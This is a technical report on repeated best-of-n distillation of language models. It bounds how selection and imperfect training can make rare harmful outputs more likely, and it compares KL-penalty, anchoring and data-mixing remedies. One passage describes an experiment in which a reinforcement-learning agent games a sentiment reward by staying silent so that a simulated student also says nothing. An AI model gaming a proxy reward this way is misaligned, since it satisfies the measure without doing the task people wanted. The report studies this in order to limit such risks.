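The result depends on whether costs really add up in this way. A trading system might decide each minute whether to buy or sell one share, while another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program. Each trade is harmless on its own, so an additive cost would be zero even for a sequence of trades that spells out a dangerous program. Including the complete record in the state would capture the harm, but each possible record would then be a separate state, and the exponential multiple would return.

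Assuming that costs are additive doesn't tighten the bound over k rounds of distillation, because every round acts on the probability of the same single output. If the model then answers T separate prompts and the total cost is the sum over answers, the expected total is at most n^k times the base model's. If the harm depends on the combination of answers, the bound is n^(kT) times the base model's expected cost.

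The same compounding can happen within a single answer, before any distillation. Best-of-4 on complete outputs has a cost bound of 4. Blockwise best-of-4, applied separately to each of ten successive pieces of an answer, has a bound of 4^10, or about a million.

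## What does imperfect distillation do to the guarantees?

The n^k ceiling on expected cost holds only if no output's density ratio exceeds n^k. Training reduces an average error without capping the ratio for each output, so a model with a very small average error can still make a few rare outputs thousands of times too likely. Later rounds of selection can then multiply the excess.

### Average error and worst-case error

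In the mildest case, the error is small for every output. Suppose no round of training raises any output's log probability by more than e above its value under exact selection. Each round's largest density ratio is then at most n·exp(e), so the cost bound after k rounds is (n·exp(e))^k times the base cost. With e = 0.1, the bound rises from 64 to 86 times the base cost for three rounds of best-of-4, and from 1,024 to 2,784 times for ten rounds of best-of-2.

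Even this limit is hard to meet for long outputs, because errors in token log-probabilities add up. If each token's log-probability is 0.01 too high, the log-probability of a 500-token output is 5 too high, so the output is 148 times too likely after one round.

The usual training losses control averages instead. Sessa and colleagues describe two. Supervised training on the winners minimises the forward KL divergence, which is the average of ln(exact probability/trained probability) over the winners. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of the model's own samples, can minimise the backward KL divergence. This is the average of ln(trained probability/exact probability) over the trained model's outputs. (BOND combines the two.)

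A forward KL of 0.01 allows the trained model to put about 1 per cent of its probability on outputs that exact selection would almost never give. If the model moves 1 per cent of its probability to such outputs and shrinks the rest in proportion, every other output becomes 1 per cent less likely, and the forward KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. This holds whether exact selection would give those outputs with probability one in a million or 10^(−30).

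The backward KL is stricter, but it still does not restore the ceiling. If the top-ranked output starts with a probability of one in a million, one round of exact best-of-4 raises it to 4 in a million. A backward KL of 0.01 allows the trained model to produce that output 0.2 per cent of the time, about 480 times as often as exact best-of-4 would. If the exact best-of-4 probability were 10^(−30), the same backward KL would still allow 0.017 per cent.

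*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an inequality that explains these figures. For any two distributions, the outputs that the first makes at least L times as likely as the second make up at most KL/(ln L − 1) of the first distribution, for L above e (about 2.72). With a KL of 0.01 and L = 480, the limit is 0.01/(6.17 − 1), or 0.19 per cent. The limit falls only with the logarithm of L, so it is not much lower for very large errors than for moderate ones.

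Chen, Huang and colleagues use the inequality for a different purpose. They measure coverage, which depends on how much of the target distribution lies on outputs that the model makes far too rare. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the forward KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They also prove that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is very large. Good coverage keeps good outputs from disappearing, but it doesn't stop a trained model from making bad outputs too common, which is the error that can break the cost bound.

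### How an early error grows

Misplaced probability can be followed from round to round with a short recursion. Let x_i be the current model's probability of some harmful set of outputs after round i. Exact selection multiplies this probability by at most n. If training then adds at most δ,

x_i ≤ n·x_(i−1) + δ.

For three rounds of best-of-4 with a base probability of one in a million and δ = 0.0001, the ceiling grows as follows.

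| Round | Exact distillation | With δ = 0.0001 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000104 |
| 2 | 0.000016 | 0.000516 |
| 3 | 0.000064 | 0.002164 |

The first round's error accounts for 0.0016 of the final 0.002164, because two more rounds of selection multiply it by 16. The second round's error accounts for 0.0004 and the third's for 0.0001. Accurate training therefore matters most in the earliest rounds.

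Solving the recursion gives

x_k ≤ n^k·x_0 + δ·(n^k − 1)/(n − 1).

The factor multiplying δ depends on how the developer divides the selection into rounds. The next table compares four ways to reach best-of-1,024, with the same δ and base probability as before.

| n | Rounds | Factor multiplying δ | Ceiling after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 5 | 341 | 0.035 |
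| 32 | 2 | 33 | 0.0043 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0.0011 |

Using many rounds with a small n saves draws but gives early errors more rounds in which to grow. A fairer comparison would fix the developer's total number of draws and assume that δ is inversely proportional to the number of winners used for training. Ten rounds of best-of-2 would then train on about 50 times as many winners per round as a single round of best-of-1,024, but the worst-case contribution of training errors would still be about 20 times larger.

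The recursion describes the worst case, in which the misplaced outputs rank at the top. Best-of-4 multiplies the probability of a rare output at reward quantile u of the current model by 4u³, which is more than 1 only above about the 63rd percentile. The factor is 0.5 at the median and about 0.03 at the 20th percentile. If training accidentally produces some gibberish and the reward model gives it a low score, the next round removes most of it, but errors with high scores become more common.

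Reward models can be least reliable on those outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses the case where a developer knows only the reward model's average squared error. In that case, best-of-N's worst-case loss of true reward is at least on the order of ε^(2/3), where ε is the root-mean-square error. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 can mean a loss of 0.01. An average over base outputs also gives almost no weight to outputs that became common only through faulty training.

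The recursion matches a known result from differential privacy, a field that limits how much one person's data can change what a program outputs. Researchers there use the hockey-stick divergence, which *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) defines as the largest value of P(B) − γ·Q(B) over all sets B. For γ = n^k, it measures how far any set's probability exceeds its ceiling. *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level Via the Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) states a weak triangle inequality for it:

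H_ab(P‖R) ≤ H_a(P‖Q) + a·H_b(Q‖R),

where H_γ is the hockey-stick divergence with multiple γ. Let P be the model after round k, Q the model before that round and R the base model, with a = n and b = n^(k−1). If the misplaced probability is at most δ for every set, the first term is at most δ, and repeating the step gives the same sum as the recursion. *Optimal Differentially Private Sampling of Unbounded Gaussians* (2025) gives an elementary proof of the inequality and traces it to a 2016 paper.

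In this language, a ceiling that holds after setting aside some probability is a smooth max-divergence. Three rounds of best-of-4 with δ = 0.0001 have a smooth max-divergence of at most ln 64, with 0.0021 set aside. To turn this into a cost bound, the developer also needs a maximum possible cost C:

expected cost ≤ n^k × base expected cost + C·δ·(n^k − 1)/(n − 1).

If the cost has no maximum, the second term has no upper limit. Taylor's original bound holds even then, so imperfect distillation weakens the guarantee and adds the assumption that the cost has a maximum.

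### What a KL reading can guarantee

Even if the measured total KL divergence from the base model after several rounds matches the value for exact best-of-n, the distillation may be inexact, and even the cost ceiling may not hold. For an event with a base probability of one in a million, the next table compares the highest probability under exact best-of-n with the highest probability that the same KL divergence allows.

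| Exact selection | KL divergence | Highest under exact selection | Highest the KL allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.0002% | 2.1% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.0004% | 6.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 0.0064% | 27% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 0.10% | 48% |

The last column comes from spending the whole KL divergence on one event. If its probability rises from p to m and all other outputs shrink in proportion, the divergence is

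m·ln(m/p) + (1 − m)·ln[(1 − m)/(1 − p)].

For p = 0.000001 and m = 0.27, this is about 3.15, just under the value for best-of-64. A lower measured KL isn't necessarily reassuring either, because Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound.

Even when distillation is imperfect, the earlier bound for sub-Gaussian costs applies with the measured KL divergence from the base model. If that divergence is 3.17, the average cost can rise by at most 2.52σ.

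With heavier tails, the KL divergence can fail to limit the expected cost. If the chance of a cost above t is exp(−√t), an event with base probability q can have a cost of about [ln(1/q)]². A fixed KL divergence allows that event to reach a probability of roughly KL/ln(1/q). The event then adds about KL × ln(1/q) to the expected cost, which grows without limit as q shrinks.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies the same weakness for proxy rewards. A model trained with a KL penalty can reach very high proxy rewards by putting a little probability on extreme outputs. Exact best-of-n can't do this to the same degree, because its Rényi divergence stays near ln n. A distilled model can have the same KL divergence as best-of-n without this limit on its Rényi divergence.

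Rényi divergences of higher order give stronger guarantees. Mironov (2017), in *Renyi Differential Privacy*, restates a bound on the probability of any event A:

P(A) ≤ [exp(D_α)·Q(A)]^((α−1)/α),

where D_α is the Rényi divergence of P from Q and the order α is above 1. Combining it with Mroueh's formulas for exact best-of-64 gives these limits for the one-in-a-million event.

| Measure | Value for best-of-64 | Limit on the event's probability |
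|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.17 | 27% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 3.47 | 0.57% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 3.90 | 0.013% |
| Max-divergence | 4.16 | 0.0064% |

The formula gives no useful limit as α approaches 1, the KL case, because the exponent approaches zero. The 27 per cent comes from the direct calculation. But higher orders are hard to estimate from samples, as the max-divergence is. If training raises an output's probability from 10^(−30) to one in a million, that output alone makes the order-2 divergence more than 41, but a sample of 10,000 outputs would usually miss it.

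A developer can learn more by looking at individual log ratios than by averaging them. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that KL divergence and coverage generally can't be estimated, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the data. In repeated distillation, though, the developer has both the current model and the base model, so they can compute the log of the ratio of the current model's probability to the base model's for any sample. After three exact rounds of best-of-4, no log ratio can exceed ln 64, or about 4.16, so a single sample above ln 64 proves the distillation was inexact.

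If none of 3,000 samples from the model is above the ceiling, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that outputs above it make up at most 0.1 per cent of the model's probability. Any harmful set of outputs then has a probability of at most 64 times its base value plus 0.001. The developer doesn't need to recognise harm to run this test, but would need about 3 million samples to confirm an excess of at most one in a million.

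### Why KL errors do not chain

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so A can be close to B and B close to C while A is far from C. Small distillation errors in successive rounds therefore do not imply a small total error. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. A trusted policy never takes some action, a model trained to imitate it takes the action with probability 0.005, and a third policy copies the imitator. The imitator's forward KL error is about 0.005 and the copy's divergence from the imitator is zero, but the KL divergence of the copy from the trusted policy is infinite.

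The directions of the two divergences matter because they average over different policies' actions. Imitation training limits the imitator's divergence from the trusted policy, averaged over the trusted policy's actions, which hardly ever include the bad one. A later KL penalty averages over the new policy's actions, but it compares the new policy with the imitator, so neither divergence compares the new policy with the trusted one.

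Rényi divergences obey a weaker inequality, which Mironov proves in a general form. One special case is

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ [(α − 1/2)/(α − 1)]·D_2α(P‖R) + D_(2α−1)(R‖Q).

Let Q be the base model, R the model after one round and P the model after two. A developer can bound the order-2 Rényi divergence of P from Q by adding 1.5 times the order-4 divergence of P from R to the order-3 divergence of R from Q. For two exact rounds of best-of-4, this gives a bound of 2.42, compared with a true value of 2.11. Bounding more rounds requires divergences at still higher orders. For a general order α, the multiplier is (α − 1/2)/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α approaches 1, so this inequality gives no bound on KL divergence, the order-1 case.

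Another special case works well for a single round. The trained model's Rényi divergence from the previous model is at most its Rényi divergence from exact selection plus ln n, the max-divergence of exact selection from the previous model. This step can't simply be repeated, because the max-divergence of an imperfectly trained model from the base is no longer known.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the base model can be an unsafe reference even before the first round. Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of a trusted person's behaviour. In a new situation, the imitator must assign some probability to the person switching to a simple but very different behaviour. A reward-seeking policy can adopt that behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends mainly on how short the behaviour's description is. More training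 data makes simple, unprecedented situations rarer, though extremely slowly, but it doesn't directly change the bound on this divergence.

"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Reinforcement learning trained an agent to play a teacher, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it when a simulated student replied positively. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of KL divergence when using natural logarithms) for each 256-token transcript. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student also said nothing. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added little.

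GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the base model's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. Their evidence comes from one base model, one deliberately poor reward and seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm their claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple.

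The proposed remedy is to limit the probability of each action instead of bounding an average over actions. A "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. With high probability, no action is then more likely than it would be under the person's own behaviour, so the imitation step has no misplaced probability. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical version for language models.

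### Outputs that never appear in training

A finite set of winners contains almost no information about very rare outputs. A model that puts 0.0001 of its probability on outputs absent from the training set loses only 0.0001 in average log-likelihood. Over 10,000 winners, the total loss is 1, so the winners are only about 2.7 times as probable under the exact model. The network's architecture and earlier training largely determine how much probability the unseen outputs receive. This kind of generalisation also lets a few draws per prompt match a much larger selection, so a developer can't simply eliminate it.

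Longer outputs make the average error harder to reduce. Chen, Huang and colleagues construct a family of models with one adjustable parameter, where learning from m examples of H tokens can leave a forward KL of at least H/(4m) with probability at least 1/4. For 10,000 winners of 400 tokens each, this bound is 0.01, which is enough to allow 1 per cent of the probability to be misplaced. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small error over complete outputs isn't guaranteed even for a very simple model.

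Training on the model's own samples misses different errors, those in states the samples don't reach. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which a bad policy matches its teacher in every state the samples reach, while a good policy differs slightly from the teacher in those states. The bad policy therefore has the lower measured loss, and later updates keep it as long as the samples miss the states where it goes wrong. A rare harmful output can persist in the same way, because the loss contains no term for it until the model samples it.

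Shortcuts in computing the loss can also misplace probability. Some methods compare teacher and student only on the teacher's k most likely tokens, after rescaling each set of probabilities to sum to 1. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this on a toy problem with 30 options. The student learned the right proportions among the top options but gave the others far more total probability than the teacher did. Adding a loss term for the total probability of the remaining options largely fixed the problem.

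Finite sampling can also make good rare outputs disappear. If a model copies the frequencies in 1,000 samples, an output with probability 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in one generation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) summarises early studies in which such repeated training gradually removed the tails of a distribution and pushed discrete systems towards states they could not leave. Selection doesn't necessarily reverse this collapse, but *No Model Required* (2026) cites work in which keeping only the highest-scoring samples slowed it.

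*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) measured the trade-off over three rounds of training a model on its own correct answers. After training, the model solved more problems than before when given 8 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 64. This happened in all four training runs on both sets of problems. Training had made some rare solutions common and others too rare to find, even though the solutions collected for training had become more varied.

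*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a basic policy-gradient method can make the best output exponentially rare while the average reward rises, even with exact gradients and therefore no sampling noise. In the paper's example, the base model gives the best output a probability of at least 1/6, and a KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. Exact best-of-n never makes the best output rarer, because each round raises its probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n. The theorem doesn't cover BOND's quantile-based reward, but the backward KL part of BOND's training also uses policy gradients.

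Losing good outputs can raise the expected cost too. In the earlier example, five exact rounds of best-of-10 nearly eliminated the catastrophic output at the 99.95th percentile. If faulty training in the first round removes everything above that percentile, the catastrophic output becomes the top-ranked one, and its probability rises from a base of one in a million to about 9.5 per cent after five rounds.

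## Can anchoring to the base model stop the accumulation?

Mixing the base model back in after every round can stop the accumulation, if the base model gets enough weight. With best-of-2, training on 60 per cent base-model samples and 40 per cent selected outputs keeps every density ratio below 3, no matter how many rounds follow. Swapping the two proportions removes that limit. Another common method, an anchor that slowly follows the trained model, only delays the growth.

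### A slow anchor

N never exceeds n if the anchor is fixed, but it grows as n^k if the developer replaces the anchor every round. J-BOND falls between these cases because Sessa and colleagues move the anchor's weights a small fraction η of the way towards those of the model in training after every training step.

An idealised calculation shows how fast N then grows. Assume that the trained model is always the exact best-of-n of the anchor, and that the anchor moves by averaging log-probabilities. If the anchor is a best-of-N of the base model, its density ratio at quantile u is proportional to u^(N−1), and the trained model's is proportional to u^(nN−1). Averaging the exponents gives

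(1 − η)(N − 1) + η(nN − 1) = N·[1 + η(n − 1)] − 1.

Each step therefore multiplies N by 1 + η(n − 1). With n = 2 and η = 0.02, the factor is 1.02 per step, 2.7 over 50 steps and about 20,000 over 500. Sessa and colleagues treat η = 0.02 as roughly equivalent to replacing the anchor every 50 steps, which would give a factor of 1,024 after 500 steps. The figure for the idealised anchor is higher because it rests on the assumption that training catches up with each new target at once.

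Halving η to 0.01 doubles the number of steps needed to reach N = 1,024, from about 350 to about 700, but no positive η puts a limit on N. In this calculation the reward at a given N doesn't depend on η, so a slower anchor requires more training steps but doesn't reduce the reward. Sessa and colleagues measured a lower KL divergence at the same reward, which the calculation doesn't predict. The extra steps also give the developer more chances to test the model before N becomes large.

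J-BOND's optional penalty on divergence from the moving anchor has a similar effect. Suppose each round minimises the KL divergence from the selected distribution plus γ times the KL divergence from the anchor, both averaged over the new model's outputs. The exact solution's log-probabilities are a weighted average of those two distributions' log-probabilities, and a full round multiplies N by 1 + (n − 1)/(1 + γ). With n = 2, the factor falls from 2 without the penalty to 1.5 for γ = 1 and 1.33 for γ = 2, but it stays above 1 however large γ is.

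### Averaging weights is not averaging distributions

The calculation averages log-probabilities, but J-BOND averages weights, which can give a different model. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, and the log-odds of the better of two outputs are a × b. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give log-odds of 4, so either model produces the better output 98 per cent of the time. Averaging the weights gives (0, 0), which produces the better output half the time. Averaging the probabilities or log-probabilities would have kept this at 98 per cent.

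An anchor and the model trained from it usually have similar weights, so the discrepancy should be much smaller in practice, but the formula for N does not bound it for rare outputs. The same caution applies to moving a model's weights partway back towards the base model.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-probabilities matters less for a cost bound. If the anchor's largest density ratio is M, exact selection raises it to nM, and averaging the probabilities gives (1 − η)M + ηnM. The ratio again grows by a factor of 1 + η(n − 1), although the result is no longer a best-of-N distribution.

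### Pulling each new model back to the base

Yang and colleagues analyse a loop that combines three distributions in every round. These are the selected distribution (the best-of-n of the current model), the current model and the base model:

new model ∝ selected^α1 · current^α2 · base^(1−α1−α2).

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the base model has very many improbable outputs and the ranking is fixed. At base quantile u, the base density is 1, the current density is proportional to u^(N−1) and the selected density is proportional to u^(nN−1). The new density is then proportional to u raised to the power α1(nN − 1) + α2(N − 1). Setting that exponent equal to N' − 1, where N' is the new equivalent n, gives

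N' = 1 − c + (c + d)·N, with c = α1 + α2 and d = α1(n − 1).

If c + d is below 1, N settles at (1 − c)/(1 − c − d). Since 1 − c is the weight on the base model, this requires the base model's weight to be more than n − 1 times the weight on the selected distribution. For best-of-2, the base model must have more weight than the selected distribution, and for best-of-4, more than three times as much.

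The next table gives N for best-of-2 with α2 = 0, starting from N = 1.

| Rounds | α1 = 0.4 | α1 = 0.5 | α1 = 0.6 | α1 = 1 (no base model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 6 | 16.6 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 11 | 113 | 1,048,576 |
| Limit | 3 | none | none | none |

At α1 = 0.6, N grows by a factor that approaches 1.2 per round, so even a base weight of 40 per cent doesn't stop the growth. Raising α2 while keeping the other two weights in the same proportion doesn't change the limit. For example, with weights of 0.2 on the selected distribution, 0.5 on the current model and 0.3 on the base, N also converges to 3, but more slowly.

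A KL penalty towards the base model can implement this rule. If each round minimises the KL divergence from the selected distribution plus γ times the KL divergence from the base, again averaged over the new model's outputs, the exact solution has α1 = 1/(1 + γ) and α2 = 0. N then settles only if γ exceeds n − 1. With n = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 3. With the same penalty towards a moving anchor, N would have no limit.

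The limit also restricts how much repeated rounds can optimize the model. The settled model is just a best-of-3 of the base model, which a developer could get from a single round with n = 3. A higher limit requires weights close to the threshold. With α1 = 0.499, N would settle at about 250 but would have reached only 46 after 100 rounds, while eight ordinary rounds of best-of-2 reach 256. The weight must also be set precisely, since raising α1 from 0.499 to 0.5 removes the limit.

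### The limit as a game

Yang and colleagues use a two-player game to describe where the loop ends up. Each player chooses a distribution over outputs. A player's payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its output scores at least as high as the opponent's, minus β times the KL divergence of its distribution from the base model. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own distribution.

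Their theorem assumes finitely many outputs, each with positive base probability, and n of at least 2. It states that the loop converges to a model that forms a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. The plain loop corresponds to β = 0. For any positive β and step size s, the matching weights are

α1 = s/[(1 + βs)(n − 1)] and α2 = (n − 1 − s)/[(1 + βs)(n − 1)].

These weights leave βs/(1 + βs) for the base model, and d is s/(1 + βs). Dividing one by the other gives β, so β measures how strongly the base model pulls relative to selection. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier limit by d then gives

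N = β/(β − 1), if β exceeds 1.

The game leads to the same answer. An output at base quantile u scores at least as high as a best-of-N opponent's output with probability u^N. The best response multiplies the base distribution by exp(N·ln u/β) = u^(N/β), which gives a best-of-(1 + N/β) distribution. At equilibrium the response matches the opponent, so N = 1 + N/β. The solution is N = 3 when β = 1.5 and N = 101 when β = 1.01.

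If β is 1 or less, no finite N solves the equation. The theorem still gives a limit because it assumes finitely many outputs. N keeps growing until individual outputs become common enough for the continuous formula to fail, so the existence of a limit is no evidence of a useful cost bound.

The proof's best-of-n formula ignores repeated draws, which can change the limit when the loop includes mixing. For two equally likely outputs with n = 2 and α1 = 0.4, the equilibrium gives the worse output a probability of 0.318. Applying the mixing rule to exact best-of-2 probabilities leads to 0.258, and a single best-of-3 would give 0.125. The theorem and the recursion for N are therefore approximations for prompts with only a few likely answers.

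The logarithm makes the game hard to solve from samples, so Yang and colleagues use a simpler game for their faster algorithm, WIND (win rate dominance). The new payoff is the plain win rate, again with a KL penalty of strength β. They prove that the equilibria of the two games get closer as β shrinks. The bound on their difference contains the factor exp(−p/(4β)), where p is the base probability of the top-scoring outputs. If p is one in a million, β has to be well below one in a million before the bound is informative, and the original loop has no useful cap when β is that small.

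For larger β the games differ in a way that matters for cost. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium of the simpler game multiplies the base distribution by a factor that varies by at most exp(1/β). Solving for the continuous case gives a largest density ratio of

β·[exp(1/β) − 1].

This cap is finite for every positive β. At β = 1 it is 1.72, whereas the log version has no limit. At β = 0.1 the cap is weak, at about 2,200.

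### Mixing base samples into the training data

A simpler device is to add base-model samples to the selected outputs before fine-tuning. Let λ be the share of base samples. An exactly trained model then has the distribution λ × base + (1 − λ) × selected. If no density ratio in the current model exceeds M, none in the selected distribution exceeds nM, so the new ceiling is

M' = λ + (1 − λ)·n·M.

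The ceiling stays finite only if (1 − λ)n is below 1, which means that λ, the share of base samples, must exceed 1 − 1/n. It then settles at λ/[1 − n(1 − λ)], which is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for best-of-2 with λ = 0.6. The share must exceed 75 per cent for best-of-4 and 93.75 per cent for best-of-16. For a q-quantilizer, 1/q replaces n, so the share must exceed 1 − q.

Below the threshold, probability piles up at the top of the proxy ranking. With best-of-2, the cumulative distribution F at base quantile u eventually satisfies

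F = λu + (1 − λ)F².

For λ = 0.4, the solution rises only to 2/3 as u approaches 1. The remaining third of the probability is concentrated on the top-ranked outputs, which are a vanishingly small share of base outputs. If the top-ranked output has a base probability of one in a million, its probability rises to about 0.07 per cent after 30 rounds, 2.6 per cent after 50 and 27 per cent after 70, and eventually approaches a third. With λ = 0.6, the same output's probability never exceeds three in a million.

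When λ is above the threshold, the ceiling holds for any scorer, even one that changes its criterion or picks maliciously. The same is true of the n^k limit without mixing, but the recursion for N in Yang and colleagues' rule holds only if the ranking is fixed.

Mixing in base samples also limits the build-up of training errors. Suppose each round adds at most δ of misplaced probability to a harmful set with base probability x_0. The set's probability then never exceeds

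x_0·λ/[1 − n(1 − λ)] + δ/[1 − n(1 − λ)].

With n = 2, λ = 0.6, x_0 = 0.000001 and δ = 0.0001, this limit is about 0.0005 for any number of rounds. Without mixing, the corresponding limit was already 0.103 after ten rounds.

However, data mixing corrects large errors slowly. If faulty training makes a top-ranked output 10,000 times too common, an exact round with λ = 0.6 lowers its density ratio only to about 8,000. Yang and colleagues' rule with α1 = 0.4 would lower it to about 80, because it averages logarithms. This benefit requires training to apply the rule accurately to rare outputs.

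### What a cap costs in reward

The next table compares methods that all limit the density ratio to 3, so they have the same cost bound. The average quantile equals the win rate against the base model. All figures are for the continuous case.

| Method | Average quantile | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Base samples in the data, n = 2, λ = 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.087 |
| Win-rate game, β ≈ 0.53 | 0.650 | 0.147 |
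| Yang and colleagues' mixing rule, n = 2, α1 = 0.4 | 0.750 | 0.432 |
| One quantilizer step, q = 1/3 | 0.833 | 1.099 |

Data mixing gives up the most reward because every output keeps at least 60 per cent of its base probability, including the worst ones. This floor also keeps rare good outputs from disappearing. Using a larger n with more base data gives up even more reward for the same ceiling. With best-of-4, a ceiling of 3 requires λ of about 0.82, and the average quantile falls to 0.567.

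Lowering λ to 0.4 raises the long-run average quantile to 0.741, slightly below the 0.750 of a single best-of-3, but there is no longer a cost bound. Too little base data can therefore give a developer a modest average reward and a large risk from the top-ranked outputs.

### Related results on curated and real data

The same threshold appears in research on generators trained on their own output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study generators trained on the images that users picked from the previous generator's output. In their model, a user sees K candidates and picks each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This selection is softer than best-of-K, but it also multiplies an image's probability by at most K.

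Without real data, they prove that the loop converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, if those have positive probability. With real data, they prove the KL divergence stays bounded if the ratio of curated to real data is below 1/(K − 1), which means that real data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the total. Their proof also works by bounding the density ratio, with the same ceiling as above.

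For K = 2 and 60 per cent real data, their limit on the KL divergence is ln 3, or 1.10. This limit is very loose, since even hard best-of-2 selection reaches only 0.087. The proof's bound on the density ratio is much tighter, because best-of-2 approaches it at the top of the ranking.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that reward still rises when real data is mixed in, as measured by the average of exp(reward), but the guaranteed gain can be small. If exp(reward) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the real data, then with K = 2 and 60 per cent real data, the guaranteed long-run rise in its average is only from 0.50 to 0.51. The guaranteed gain also approaches zero as the share of real data does, even though the actual reward then approaches its maximum.

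They tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the model trained only on curated images, with a classifier's confidence as the reward, the class proportions became increasingly uneven, even though the reward didn't refer to any particular class. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly uniform while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Each round kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images. If each kept image was chosen from 20, the theorem would have required more than 95 per cent real data, so when selection is soft, the loop may be stable with much less real data than the theorem requires.

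*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested hostile selection in other CIFAR-10 experiments. Real data moved the generated images back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect the model. This fits the threshold result, in which real data protects against any selector only when its share is high enough.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting where users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough initial advantage comes to dominate, and preferences shift to favour it. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model and the preferences converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point.

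The proven condition is extremely strict. Even with fixed preferences, it limits curated data to about 0.7 per cent of the total when τ, which sets how sharply users favour high rewards, is 1. At τ = 5, the value Wei and colleagues used in their main experiments, the limit is about one part in a billion. They used 10 per cent curated data, and the class proportions still stayed near uniform from both starting preferences. They acknowledge that the constants behind the condition are worst-case values.

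A unique equilibrium can also be a bad one. The paper gives an exact formula for the equilibrium when preferences are fixed and K is very large. For an output with a base probability of one in a million and a training set with 60 per cent reference data, the formula gives an equilibrium probability of three in a million if exp(τ × reward) is twice as high for that output as for every other output. If it is ten times as high, the probability settles at about a third. The threshold in this setting depends on how strongly users prefer the output, because K no longer limits the selection.

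The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. In one CIFAR-10 run, Wei and colleagues weighted the reference data towards four classes they wanted to preserve. This data was only a third of the training set, but after 20 rounds each of the four classes still made up at least 8.4 per cent of the generated images. When uniform reference data was half of the training set, their shares were between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent.

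## What have experiments with repeated distillation shown?

In published experiments, repeated best-of-n distillation keeps raising the proxy reward, and each gain comes with about as much KL divergence as the same gain from a single selection from more samples. No published experiment has tested whether k rounds of real training produce best-of-n^k. The experiments on BOND (2024) and WIND (2024, revised 2025) did not measure hidden costs or the probabilities of rare outputs.

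### BOND's loss and the summarisation test

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the forward and backward KL divergences, which Sessa and colleagues call the Jeffreys divergence. The forward part is the supervised loss on the winners. The backward part rewards each sample by the logarithm of its quantile under the anchor and penalises the model, with strength 1/(N − 1), for moving away from the anchor.

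They first tested this loss without repeating the distillation. They trained a T5 language model to summarise news articles, using a reward model that scored whether each summary followed from its article. With N = 8, equal weights brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution, as measured by KL divergence in both directions. Training with the supervised loss alone gave a clearly lower average quantile. The results for N = 4 and N = 16 were similar.

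Sessa and colleagues ran repeated distillation with n = 2 and n = 4, replacing the anchor every 1,000 training steps, and compared it with single-stage training at N = 4, 8 and 16. The single-stage models stopped improving, sooner for smaller N. The repeated runs continued to improve, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. When they plotted the average log quantile against the KL divergence from the base model, the repeated and single-stage runs followed essentially the same curve.

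This supports only part of the n^k identity. An exact best-of-N model has an average log quantile of L = −1/N, so its KL divergence is

KL = −ln(−L) − 1 − L.

Every best-of-N model lies on this curve, so a loop that multiplied N by 1.5 each round instead of 2 would follow the same curve more slowly. To test the identity, a researcher would have to check how far along the curve the model had moved each time the anchor changed. With n = 2, N should be 2 after the first 1,000 steps, 4 after the second 1,000 and 8 after the third.

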